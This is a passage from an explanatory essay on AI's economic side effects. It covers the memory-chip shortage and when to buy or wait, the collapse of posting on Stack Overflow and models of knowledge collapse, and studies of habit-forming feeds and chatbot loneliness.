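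A manufacturer can also switch a production line from one kind of memory to the other. Before the shortage, HBM cost four to five times as much per gigabit as server DDR5, according to TrendForce. A wafer of HBM yields a third as many gigabits as a wafer of DDR5, so it brought in 1.3 to 1.7 times as much revenue. By September 2026, however, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $48, or $3 a gigabit. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce expects HBM4, a new generation of HBM, to cost between $3 and $5.50 a gigabit in 2027. At those prices, a wafer of DDR5 would bring in at least 60 per cent more than a wafer of HBM. Tom's Hardware still described HBM as about five times as expensive as DDR5 in August 2026, but that would put HBM at around $15 a gigabit, well above TrendForce's range.

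Some suppliers had begun moving capacity back to DDR5 by January 2026. TrendForce doesn't say how long a switch takes or what it costs, but a rough estimate of the loss a manufacturer could afford is possible from prices. The wafer area that yields one gigabit of HBM, worth $5.50, could instead yield three gigabits of DDR5, worth $9. If a manufacturer lost three months of HBM output by switching, it would lose $16.50 for each such area it processes per month, then gain $3.50 a month and recover the loss in less than five months. This ignores differences in production costs and the equipment for stacking HBM, which would have no other use. Still, switching a line looks far easier to reverse than building a factory, which CSIS says costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years.

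Switching a production line back to ordinary memory might not help phone buyers, because cloud companies want DDR5 too. IDC expects much of the new capacity to go to AI and server customers first.

Data centres are the hardest part to reverse because their owners cannot move a building or a grid connection. CSIS projects that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet will together spend about $650 billion on AI data centres in 2026, up from $217 billion in 2024. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will rise from 47 per cent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68 per cent in 2027, while total spending grows by 50 per cent. Those figures imply that spending on memory will more than double while spending on everything else falls by about 9 per cent.

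Owners can resell the chips, and resale value reduces the loss from acting early, as it did for the clean power plant. But owners are most likely to want to sell at the same time, when demand for AI is weak. The chips may therefore be hard to sell when their owners need the money, even if they sell easily during a shortage. Multi-year contracts are also difficult to undo, since they oblige the buyer to pay and limit the manufacturer's freedom to switch its lines back.

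### Delay or lasting loss for other users

If memory becomes plentiful again in 2028, phone makers can go back to making cheap phones. This is much easier than restoring a forest, so the main harm to phone buyers could be having to wait. On IDC's figures, people will buy about 490 million fewer phones over 2026 and 2027 than if sales had stayed at the 2025 level. Many of the people who would have bought one already own a phone and will keep it longer.

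The loss is greater for people who were about to buy their first smartphone. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. In February 2026, IDC's Popal and Jeronimo (2026) predicted the steepest overall decline, 20.6 per cent, in the Middle East and Africa. Someone who buys a first phone two years late can't recover those two years of use, although a second-hand phone may make up for some of the loss.

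Popal and Jeronimo also expected memory prices to remain high enough to make phones under $100, a market of 171 million devices, "permanently uneconomical". That would be a lasting loss, but the prediction depends on memory prices many years ahead. The same forecast included a 2 per cent recovery in phone shipments in 2027, but IDC now expects a double-digit fall that year. If IDC could misjudge the next year by that much, its prediction of a permanent change may also be wrong. A large surplus of memory could make such phones profitable again.

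The shortage's effect on research is harder to assess. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* warns that smaller companies, universities and even governments will have less access to computing because they cannot absorb the higher costs. A mathematician can usually run the same calculation two years later, but a doctoral student whose funding ends in the meantime may never run it. A hospital that gets a new device two years late cannot treat the patients who needed it earlier. CSIS does not estimate how much research the shortage has prevented, so it is unclear whether such losses are large.

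Car makers need a long time to test and approve components, which ties them to their existing suppliers. They can therefore struggle to avoid even a temporary shortage by buying elsewhere.

### When to wait for a cheaper chip

A company that wants computing capacity must decide whether to buy now or wait for a lower price. Suppose that a chip costs $40,000 today and will cost $28,000 in a year. If the company buys today, it will earn $20,000 from the chip during that year, after running costs. Ignoring interest, waiting saves $12,000 but loses $20,000, so buying now is better by $8,000. Waiting is better only if the company would earn less than $12,000 from the chip in the first year.

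This break-even figure is the value the chip loses over the year. At 10 per cent interest, the company also gives up $4,000 it could have earned on the purchase price, so the chip must earn $16,000 by the end of the year to justify buying now. Age can raise the figure further, because a year-old chip will wear out or become outdated sooner than a new one. If the used chip is worth only $21,000 when a new one costs $28,000, the break-even figure rises to $23,000. The company should then wait, even though the price of a new chip falls by much less than $20,000.

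So far the company knows what will happen, and any value of waiting comes from the lower price. Now suppose it does not know how strong demand for computing will be after the first year. From then on, the chip will earn a total of either $50,000 or $10,000, with equal odds, and the company will learn which before the first year ends. Again ignoring interest and ageing, its choices are as follows.

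| Plan | Profit if demand is strong | Profit if demand is weak | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | $30,000 | −$10,000 | $10,000 |
| Buy next year, whatever happens | $22,000 | −$18,000 | $2,000 |
| Buy next year only if demand is strong | $22,000 | $0 | $11,000 |

Without the chance to learn, buying now would be better than waiting by $8,000. But the QOV is $9,000, from a 50% chance of avoiding an $18,000 loss, so waiting is better by $1,000. The chance to learn also raises the first-year earnings needed to justify buying now from $12,000 to $21,000.

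Small changes reverse the result. The company should buy now if it could sell the chip for more than $12,000 when demand turned out to be weak, or if there were more than about a 9 per cent chance that it could not get a chip next year at all. The risk of not getting one is serious when other companies are signing contracts for years of output. Herbst quotes the head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, who said that even its contracts no longer brought enough supply and that it was paying extra on the spot market. Each buyer then has a reason to order early, which leaves less for everyone else.

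In this example, waiting is also worthwhile only if the price falls below $30,000 next year. A company that waited for cheaper memory in October 2025 would have paid more than five times as much by the following September.

### A small purchase first

Companies can also start small. Tewari compares three choices for a firm considering an AI system: install it now, wait a period, or pay for a limited trial that teaches the firm how to use AI but earns nothing directly. Renting a little computing time before buying chips could serve as such a trial.

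In Tewari's model, a firm's earnings in each period equal its own skill, k, multiplied by the quality of the AI it uses, m. Quality today is m₀, and next period the best available quality will be M, whose average is μ. Installing the system costs I, and β is the discount factor. With the model's scale factor set to 1, the three choices are worth:

- Install now: km₀ − I + β(k + d)[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]
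- Wait: β × E[max(kM − I, 0)]
- Run a trial: −p + β × E[max((k + l)M − I, 0)]

Here d is the skill gained by running the full system, l is the skill gained from the trial, and p is the cost of the trial. ρ is the share of later improvements that the firm can add to an installed system without another large payment. It would be high for software that lets the firm swap in a better model, and low for software built around one model.

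More uncertainty about M, with the same average, makes waiting and trials more valuable, because the firm can decline to install the system if progress is disappointing. The value of installing now depends only on the average, so it does not change. A trial is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the skill it builds is greater than its cost. If the firm learns enough from the trial that remains useful later, the trial is better than both waiting and installing now. Any skill the firm would gain by running the full system makes installing now more attractive.

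Tewari's numerical example sets today's quality at 1. The table combines its published results with values calculated from the same formula.

| Average quality next period | Install now, absorbing 20% of progress | Install now, absorbing 80% | Run a trial | Wait | Share a system must absorb to justify installing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.17 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 66% |
| 1.8 | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 48% |
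| 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 73% |

Faster progress at first makes installing now easier to justify, because a flexible system benefits from the improvements. Beyond some point, faster progress makes installing now harder to justify, because a trial gives the firm access to even larger gains. Tewari presents this pattern as a feature of the example rather than a general law, and chose the numbers to illustrate the model. The model also assumes that the firm knows in advance how much a trial will teach it. Even so, the example shows that when a firm can learn only by acting, a small purchase may keep more of its later choices open than buying everything or buying nothing.

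### High prices and new factories

Many economists would say the market is responding to the shortage as it should. High prices move memory to the customers who will pay most for it, encourage everyone to use less, and make new factories profitable. The three large manufacturers make a version of this argument. CSIS reports that they oppose government intervention because they say it could distort the market and worsen the shortage.

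Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on new factories in South Korea, according to CSIS, and Counterpoint Research expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028. Manufacturers would have had less reason to build new factories if governments had held prices down to protect phone buyers.

The argument is weaker as a defence of who gets the memory today. How much buyers will pay depends on their wealth as well as their need. A family buying its first phone cannot outbid a cloud company, even if the family would benefit much more from the memory. A university's budget also doesn't reflect all the benefits of its research to other people.

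High prices may also reflect decisions by a few sellers. IDC (2026) concluded in June that the large manufacturers were deliberately managing supply instead of producing as much as they could. In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected supply from leading manufacturers to fall by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters. Those sources are anonymous, and such a large fall is hard to reconcile with the growth in capacity. But competitive sellers would have little reason to restrict shipments at record prices unless they expected to sell for more later.

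The manufacturers also have a more ordinary reason for caution. The analyst Ben Bajarin told Tom's Hardware that chipmakers were "very concerned about overcapacity" because their industry has always been cyclical. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, whom Herbst cites, expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and warns that past memory booms ended when new supply arrived. TrendForce forecasts a flash-memory surplus in 2027, so the boom may end even sooner in that part of the market.

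A manufacturer therefore has its own option to wait. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion and is equally likely to face strong demand, earning $40 billion over its life, or a glut, earning $10 billion. Building now yields an average profit of $5 billion. If the manufacturer waits a year and builds only if demand is still strong, it loses $4 billion of earnings when it does build, but avoids a $10 billion loss in a glut. Its average profit is then $8 billion, so it waits, and its customers are short of chips for another year.

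A long-term contract can change that decision. If customers guarantee the factory at least $18 billion of earnings even in a glut, building at once has an average profit of $9 billion, and the manufacturer no longer gains by waiting. The contracts that keep memory from phone makers today may also bring new factories sooner. Counterpoint Research warns that server customers may be ordering the same memory twice to make sure of getting it. If so, some of the demand behind the new factories does not exist, and a glut is more likely than it appears from the orders.

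## Stack Overflow, the open web and the supply of new knowledge

*Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* likens AI developers' use of shared online resources to the "tragedy of the commons", in which people exhaust a shared pasture or fishery because each of them takes too much. The economics of fishing is therefore a natural place to start when asking whether AI companies can use up the open web. Next year's fish come from the ones people leave in the sea, whereas a chip factory's output next year does not depend on how many chips its customers leave unused today.

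### How many fish to leave in the sea

A fish population adds little in a year when it is very small, the most when it is half as large as its habitat can support, and nothing when the habitat is full. Let x be the stock, K the largest stock the habitat can support, and r the growth rate of a very small population. Growth in a year is then

rx(1 − x/K).

An owner can sell a tonne of fish today and earn interest on the money, or leave it in the sea to breed. At the best stock, the last tonne earns the same either way. Strulik (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems*, works out what this implies when the cost of catching fish does not depend on how many there are. With a discount rate of δ, the best long-run stock is

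(K/2)(1 − δ/r).

Suppose the habitat can support 100,000 tonnes of fish and r is 5 per cent. An owner who does not discount the future keeps 50,000 tonnes and catches 1,250 tonnes a year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the owner keeps only 20,000 tonnes and catches 800 a year. At 6 per cent the best stock is zero, because the fish never breed fast enough to match the interest on the money from selling them.

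The mathematician Colin Clark made this point about whales and other slow-breeding animals in 1973. Struben quotes his conclusion in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*: a profit-maximising owner will drive a species to extinction if the discount rate is more than twice the species' maximum reproductive potential. Clark's threshold is higher than the simple formula's. His model also includes the cost of catching the animals, which gives an owner a reason to leave more of them.

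This result depends heavily on harvest costs. Sinn (1982) found that changing the harvest-cost assumption in one well-known model was enough to save even a very slow-growing species. Fraser, Roberts and Brock write in *The economics of species extinction* that many researchers doubt harvesting alone often causes extinction, because the last animals cost so much to find. Extinction usually also involves another cause, such as habitat loss. Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, adds that a living stock can be valuable for its genes, which is a reason to keep more of it. Strulik shows that an owner whose discount rate falls towards zero over time will never choose extinction, since the rate must eventually drop below r.

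All of this assumes a single owner. Gordon (1954) argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that overfishing happens because nobody owns the fish in the sea. Suppose fish sell for $1,000 a tonne, and catching a tonne costs $200 when the stock is 50,000 tonnes and $1,000 when it is 10,000. New boats arrive as long as they can make a profit, so the stock falls to 10,000 tonnes. The boats then catch only 450 tonnes a year in total and earn nothing above their costs. Even a patient captain would gain nothing by leaving fish to breed, because other boats would catch them.

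Unlike fishing, copying text that is already online does not shrink the stock, so there is no best amount to hold back. AI can still do harm if people write less new text, if owners close their sites, or if AI-generated text crowds out reliable text. A fall in new writing is more like habitat loss than fishing, because the existing stock survives but stops renewing itself.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

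Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers ask and answer technical questions. Activity was falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Users posted about 110,000 questions and answers a week in 2016, but about 60,000 by 2022. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, the number fell to about 40,000.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how much of this fall ChatGPT caused by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time. The other two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, many of whom could not easily use ChatGPT. Anything unrelated to ChatGPT that reduced posting everywhere should have reduced it on these sites too.

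Posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent relative to the other sites after six months, and by 15 per cent on average over the whole period. The true effect was probably larger, since some users of the other sites must have switched to ChatGPT too. Votes per post hardly changed, and experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, so ChatGPT was not just replacing poor questions. Posting fell most steeply for widely used programming languages, on which ChatGPT had the most training data.

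Most of the decline came later. PPC Land (2026) reports the number of questions, excluding answers, from the site's own database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

In July 2026 programmers asked 1,442 questions on Stack Overflow, 99.3 per cent fewer than in the peak month of March 2014. From 2016 to 2022 the annual number fell by about 8 per cent a year. If that rate had continued, programmers would have asked about a million questions in 2025, nearly ten times the actual number.

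That comparison is weaker evidence than the 25 per cent estimate because it has no similar sites to show what else changed. Stack Overflow also had a reputation for treating newcomers harshly. PPC Land cites research in which 49 per cent of 968 posts by new users met obstacles, such as moderators closing the question or nobody replying. But users were complaining about this years before ChatGPT, while the site was still getting more than a million questions a year. Once a forum starts to decline, it can also keep declining, because people have less reason to ask when few experts are there to answer.

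Losing questions matters less if they repeat old ones, just as drug research loses little when one of many similar species disappears. Neha Sharma of the Wharton School and Simin Li of Tulane University tested whether the lost questions were repeats, using about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, Knowledge at Wharton reports. They counted a question as novel if its topic labels had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, questions with familiar combinations of labels fell by 13.4 per cent, or about 10,700 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9 per cent, or about 1,700 a month. By the seventh month after the release, novel questions made up 40.9 per cent of the total, the highest share since at least 2020.

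In 2023, programmers seemed to be taking routine problems to ChatGPT and unusual ones to each other. They can't still be sharing unusual problems on the same scale. Sharma and Li's figures imply about 44,500 novel questions a month after ChatGPT's release. By July 2026 that number had fallen by about 97 per cent, even if every question asked that month was novel.

Wikipedia shows a milder version of the same pattern. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, cite a study that found people read and wrote articles less in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8 per cent over a year, although automated programs raised total visits.

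### Closed sites and paid access

Those automated programs, called crawlers, copy web pages in bulk. A site's owner can ask them to stay away by listing them in a public file called robots.txt, or can forbid copying in the terms of service. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* cites a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues that recorded a significant rise in such restrictions. Because robots.txt identifies crawlers by name rather than by purpose, an owner who wants to stop AI companies may also shut out researchers and web archives.

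Closing a site is usually easy to reverse, because the owner can lift the restriction in minutes. But if the restriction stops archives from copying a page and the owner later deletes it, nobody can get the page back. Archiving a page preserves the option of using it later without taking anything from its current readers, whereas leaving a river undammed means giving up the power it could generate. The chance that someone will later find the page useful therefore has to justify only the low cost of copying and storing it.

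Serving crawlers also costs websites money. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that crawlers accounted for 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. The bandwidth it used for downloads of images, video and sound had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. It had trouble serving human readers during busy periods.

The foundation has since agreed paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) accept that companies should pay for heavy use, but say the deals come uncomfortably close to enclosure. They worry that if a few AI companies supply much of Wikipedia's budget, those companies will gain influence over how it is run because they can threaten to stop paying. They propose capping each company's share of the budget and reserving some of the money for Wikipedia's less developed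 language editions.

The word "enclosure" fits these deals only loosely, because companies pay for fast, reliable bulk delivery while anyone can still read and copy the articles. Williams, who applies the word to AI training itself, also argues that AI undermines the communities that produce shared knowledge. Those communities can suffer even if all existing pages stay open.

Property rights have rescued some shared resources. Fraser and colleagues describe how hunters nearly wiped out the vicuña, a wild relative of the llama, before Andean communities gained the right to shear the animals and sell the wool. Paying the people who maintain a website could also give them a reason to continue. But reading, unlike hunting, doesn't use up the resource. A website that charges for all access loses readers who would have cost it almost nothing, so it makes more sense to charge for heavy use of the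 servers.

According to PPC Land, Reddit earned $36 million from licensing data in one quarter and $549 million from advertising. Stack Overflow has less bargaining power than Reddit because its contributors' posts are licensed for anyone to reuse on certain conditions.

### Training on AI-generated text

AI-generated text can also contaminate the training data of later models. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that models deteriorate when each is trained on the previous one's output, an effect they called *model collapse*. Kallel and El Louadi explain in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) that rare cases gradually disappear from the data.

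For example, suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model learns to reproduce that proportion exactly. A developer then trains a second model on 1,000 documents generated by the first. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, the second model never learns about it, and neither does any model trained only on the second model's output.

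The loss is permanent only if developers discard the earlier documents. Suppose instead that each model estimates a single number, such as an average height, and then generates a new batch of data of the same size for its successor. If every model uses only the latest batch, the errors add up, and after ten generations the expected squared error is ten times the first model's. If every model uses all the batches so far, including the original measurements, each new batch has less influence than the last. After t generations, the expected squared error relative to the first model's is

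1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t².

That is 1.55 after ten generations and never more than about 1.64. The original data limit how large the error grows but do not remove it.

Later research found that the mixture also matters for language models, which are far more complicated. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies by Maini and colleagues (2024) and Kang and colleagues (2025) as evidence that adding generated text to human writing can make training more efficient. The generated text is often a rephrasing of what people wrote. Training on generated text alone can make a model worse.

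Model collapse is therefore avoidable for knowledge people have already written down, as long as somebody keeps a clean copy. Stack Overflow's archive of about 24 million questions and 36 million answers survives, and most of it predates ChatGPT. But old text cannot explain a programming tool released last month. Plant breeders face a similar problem. Fisher reports that wheat in the American Northwest loses its resistance to rust, a fungal disease, within about five years, and breeders then need new genes from wild varieties.

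Contamination also uses up time that volunteers could spend writing. AI-generated text can look careful and still contain false claims or invented sources, so someone has to check it and remove the errors. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* warns that this work is hardest for small groups, such as the editors of encyclopedias in minority languages.

### A model of knowledge collapse

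Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of what could happen if people stop adding to shared knowledge. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and facts about the particular case. A doctor, for example, needs to know how a disease works as well as facts about the patient. The model treats those facts as worthless without the general knowledge.

People learn about their own case by making an effort, and as a by-product they add a little to general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a strange bug mainly wants to repair one system, but a public note about it can help thousands of others. Each contribution is so small that its author gains nothing from it. In the basic model, AI only gives advice about individual cases. This advice helps the person who asks, but it also gives them less reason to make an effort, so they add less to general knowledge.

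General knowledge also goes out of date, because diseases and software change. Let X measure how precisely a community knows the general facts. Each of N people makes an effort e, each unit of effort adds λ to shared knowledge, and D measures how much the world changes between periods. Then

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λNe) + D.

Suppose D is 0.1 and X is 5. Contributions of 5 per period are just enough to keep X constant, since 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI halves contributions to 2.5, X gradually falls to about 3.9. But people then have less general knowledge to apply to their own cases, so effort becomes less rewarding and they contribute even less.

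Whether this spiral ends depends on how strongly people respond to the reward. When X is small, a community needs contributions of about DX² to maintain X, so halving X cuts the amount needed to a quarter. The reward for effort falls with the square root of X. If the *elasticity* of effort is 4, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by 4 per cent, halving X also cuts actual contributions to a quarter.

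If the elasticity is below 4, effort falls more slowly than the amount needed, and knowledge settles at some positive level. More accurate AI lowers that level but does not create a trap. If the elasticity is above 4, effort falls faster than the amount needed, and a community with too little knowledge slides towards none. Acemoglu and colleagues call this *knowledge collapse*, where people still receive excellent advice about their own cases but no longer understand enough to use it.

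With an elasticity above 4, a community that starts with enough knowledge keeps most of it as long as AI's accuracy stays below a threshold. The amount it needs to start with rises as AI improves, and above the threshold every community's knowledge collapses. Just below the threshold, better AI leaves people knowing less about their own cases, because they lose more by making less effort than they gain from the AI's advice.

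Under a mild further assumption, long-run welfare rises with AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls, whether the elasticity is high or low. The best accuracy is always below the collapse threshold, but it may be close to it. By the paper's formula, it is more than 80 per cent of the threshold when very many people share knowledge and the elasticity is above 4. A regulator who aimed for the best accuracy but overestimated the threshold by a quarter could therefore cause a collapse.

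Acemoglu and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is for a regulator to add random errors to AI's personalised advice, which they call *garbling*. If knowledge had already fallen too far, the regulator would first block the advice until people had rebuilt the stock, then allow it up to the best accuracy. The second is to share human knowledge more widely, which always raises welfare in the model because each person's effort helps more people. Sharing gives limited protection, however, because the collapse threshold rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who share, so each tenfold increase in that number raises the threshold by roughly the same amount.

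Unlike the economics of dams and power plants, the model has nobody waiting for better information. It is closer to the economics of an open-access fishery. People contribute too little knowledge because the benefit goes to others, much as captains take too many fish because the harm falls on others. The irreversibility comes from the tipping point. If knowledge falls so low that effort would keep shrinking even without AI, blocking AI advice no longer stops the decline.

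### Experts, new discoveries and an unmeasured number

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike. Human groups include older people who no longer have children to raise but help feed and teach the young. Robbins argues that senior experts similarly maintain knowledge because they care about their students, profession or reputation, so AI advice does not remove their reason to contribute.

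Even a few such experts would keep shared knowledge from disappearing, though the loss would still be serious. In the example above, suppose that they contribute only 0.05 per period, a hundredth of the original total, and everyone else stops. X then settles at about 0.68 instead of zero. By the model's standard of accuracy, people would get the general facts right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when X was 5.

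Stack Overflow is a poor example of such protection, though. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that its most experienced users reduced their posting about as much as others did. One likely reason is that experts can't post answers unless other people ask questions. Robbins's argument is stronger for textbook authors, or for hospitals and universities that pay people to teach.

Kallel and El Louadi object to Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein shapes biologists everywhere can use. The objection applies only to the basic model, because an extension in the paper lets AI supply some general knowledge. Zero knowledge is then no longer a stable outcome, although more accurate personal advice still reduces human effort and shared knowledge.

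AI might also help people share more of what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi mention a developer who uses an assistant to turn a one-off repair into public documentation. If AI halved the developer's effort but tripled the public benefit of each hour, shared knowledge would grow faster. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a similar possibility, in which AI gets better at pooling human knowledge as its advice improves, but knowledge still disappears eventually unless the pooling improves fast enough.

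Kallel and El Louadi also object that people have feared that technology would weaken their minds ever since Plato's Socrates warned that writing would make them forgetful, yet earlier technologies mostly extended human thought. They acknowledge that this precedent is weaker for a system that does the reasoning itself. They doubt that any company would make its own product worse, or that governments would agree to require it. They think rules for a single profession, such as medicine, are more realistic.

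Their most important criticism is that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends. An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that people would make about a third less effort if effort became 10 per cent less rewarding. Doctors and engineers may respond much less, because they have legal duties to meet and licences and reputations to protect. The decline of Stack Overflow does not prove that the elasticity is high either, because a programmer who stops posting may still be learning in private.

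Researchers can measure how strongly people respond to better AI only by observing people who have it, so a regulator that blocked it everywhere would learn nothing about this elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams, firms or places that adopt AI assistants at different times, and counting what their members contribute in public. Such a study would show how quickly people respond at first, but the long-run response could be quite different.

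They also identify a prediction that could prove the theory wrong. If a field has passed the collapse threshold, AI advice in it should eventually get worse, because that advice depends on shared knowledge that people no longer renew. In programming, the obvious test case, AI systems have so far become much better at writing software, even as public questions nearly vanished. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Dropbox's former chief technology officer, Aditya Agarwal: "we will never ever write code by hand again." Either the damage takes longer to appear, or AI developers have found other sources of information.

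### Private chats and tasks that computers can check

Conversations with chatbots are one such source. A programmer who pastes in an error message, tries the suggested repair and reports that it failed has supplied much of what a Stack Overflow discussion would have contained. The information may therefore have moved rather than disappeared, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that we cannot tell which happened by counting public posts.

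The move from Stack Overflow to chatbots still matters because chat records belong to the companies that run the chatbots. Other programmers cannot search them or correct a wrong answer. Rival developers cannot train on them, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn could entrench whichever company attracts the most users first. Private chats may replace much of what Stack Overflow used to provide for that company's next model, but they replace little of it for everyone else.

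Tasks whose answers a computer can check are another source of new knowledge. A program can run its own tests, and proof-checking software can confirm each step of a theorem. Acemoglu and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and AI systems that search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Such systems can go beyond existing human writing because they can use the rules of the game or a proof checker to determine which attempts succeeded. Automatic checking also helps explain why the loss of its main public forum has not harmed programming more.

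The method works less well where checking is slow or expensive. Confirming a new treatment's long-term effects takes years, and a computer can't test whether an account of a village's history is true. In those fields, AI-generated text adds little unless somebody collects new evidence. Even in programming, a test can show that code works today, but not that a supplier plans to withdraw a service the code relies on.

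AI companies can also pay people for what volunteers once gave away. Williams notes that these companies are spending more and more on creating their own training data. This weakens the fear that the supply of new knowledge will run out, since a company that runs short of useful examples has a reason to buy them. But it has little reason to publish what it buys, because its competitors would benefit.

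None of these sources has to be private. Biologists can use AlphaFold's predictions because its developers released them, and an AI company could publish solutions to common software problems after removing personal details. Until companies do so, these solutions are easier to lose than Stack Overflow's, which anyone may copy and which can therefore outlast the website. A private chat log lasts only as long as its owner keeps it, and there are often good privacy reasons to delete it.

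## Feeds, chatbots, tutors and human attention

Programmers who stopped posting on Stack Overflow spent that time on something else. Attention is a flow, like computing time. An unused hour can't be saved for later, so leaving it empty has no quasi-option value (QOV). An hour spent on a social media feed is not available for a friend or a textbook, but AI products can't use up attention as mining uses up ore, because everyone gets another 24 hours the next day.

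Any lasting loss must be in what people build with their attention. Practice builds skills, conversation builds friendships, and repeated use of an app builds a habit. All three persist from day to day, and some are slow to rebuild. The case for caution depends on how long the effects of AI use last and how hard they are to reverse.

### Habits and social media feeds

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, treat a habit as a stock that grows with use and fades without it. Let x be a person's daily use over three weeks, s the habit they started with, and ρ the share that survives into the next three weeks. Then

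s(next) = ρ(s + x).

Each unit of s raises daily use by λ. The economists estimated ρ at about 0.30 and λ at about 1.15. Someone who uses an app for 10 extra minutes a day for three weeks therefore starts the next three weeks with 3 more units of habit and uses the app for about 3.4 more minutes a day. That extra use sustains part of the habit, so the effect is still about 2.2 minutes a day in the three weeks after that.

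A habit such as exercise can be good for people. Allcott and colleagues call a habit an addiction only when it comes with a self-control problem, meaning that people do more of it in the moment than they would have chosen in advance.

They estimated both forces in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. A phone app recorded the time each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. For three weeks, the economists paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut, and the group reduced its use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, its use was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes below. If the habit kept fading at the estimated rate, the difference would fall below a minute a day within six months.

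Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end of the experiment. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks.

The economists' main estimate is that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the measured effect of 22 minutes because it includes habits. In the model, temptation directly adds about 24 minutes a day. In the long run, each minute of use creates enough habit to add about half a minute more, so the total is 24 + 12 + 6 and so on, or about 48. However, the effect of the limits shrank slightly during the experiment, while the model predicts that it should have grown as habits weakened. The 22-minute figure is therefore better supported than the 48, although most of the alternative assumptions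 the economists tried gave an even larger effect.

Participants correctly predicted that cutting back would make it easier to use less later. Yet when they learned three weeks ahead that payments were coming, they hardly cut back in preparation. Their response was 12 per cent of what the model predicts for people who take full account of their habits. If people don't act on what they know about a habit, giving them better information may do little good.

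The experiment covered whole apps, so it does not show how much of the problem comes from the AI systems that choose what appears in a feed. It also took place before short videos spread across the main platforms. In a policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe a later experiment in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram for five extra weeks. Their well-being rose by about 0.05 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely results vary from person to person. That experiment also removed whole apps. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would have to compare people who see ranked feeds with people who see unranked feeds on the same app. New York's SAFE for Kids Act targets ranking by barring platforms from showing algorithmically selected feeds to under-18s without a parent's consent.

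### Company from a chatbot

People who replace friends with a chatbot could lose more than time, because those friends may not be there when they want them back. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, looked for early signs of this in a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

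Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those who had either voice ended slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those who used text. People given personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. The differences in loneliness were only 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Adjusting for time also weakens the comparison, because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text.

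In the most worrying result, people who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after allowing for how they had started. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. Someone whose closest friend moves away during the study might become lonelier and so use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain this.

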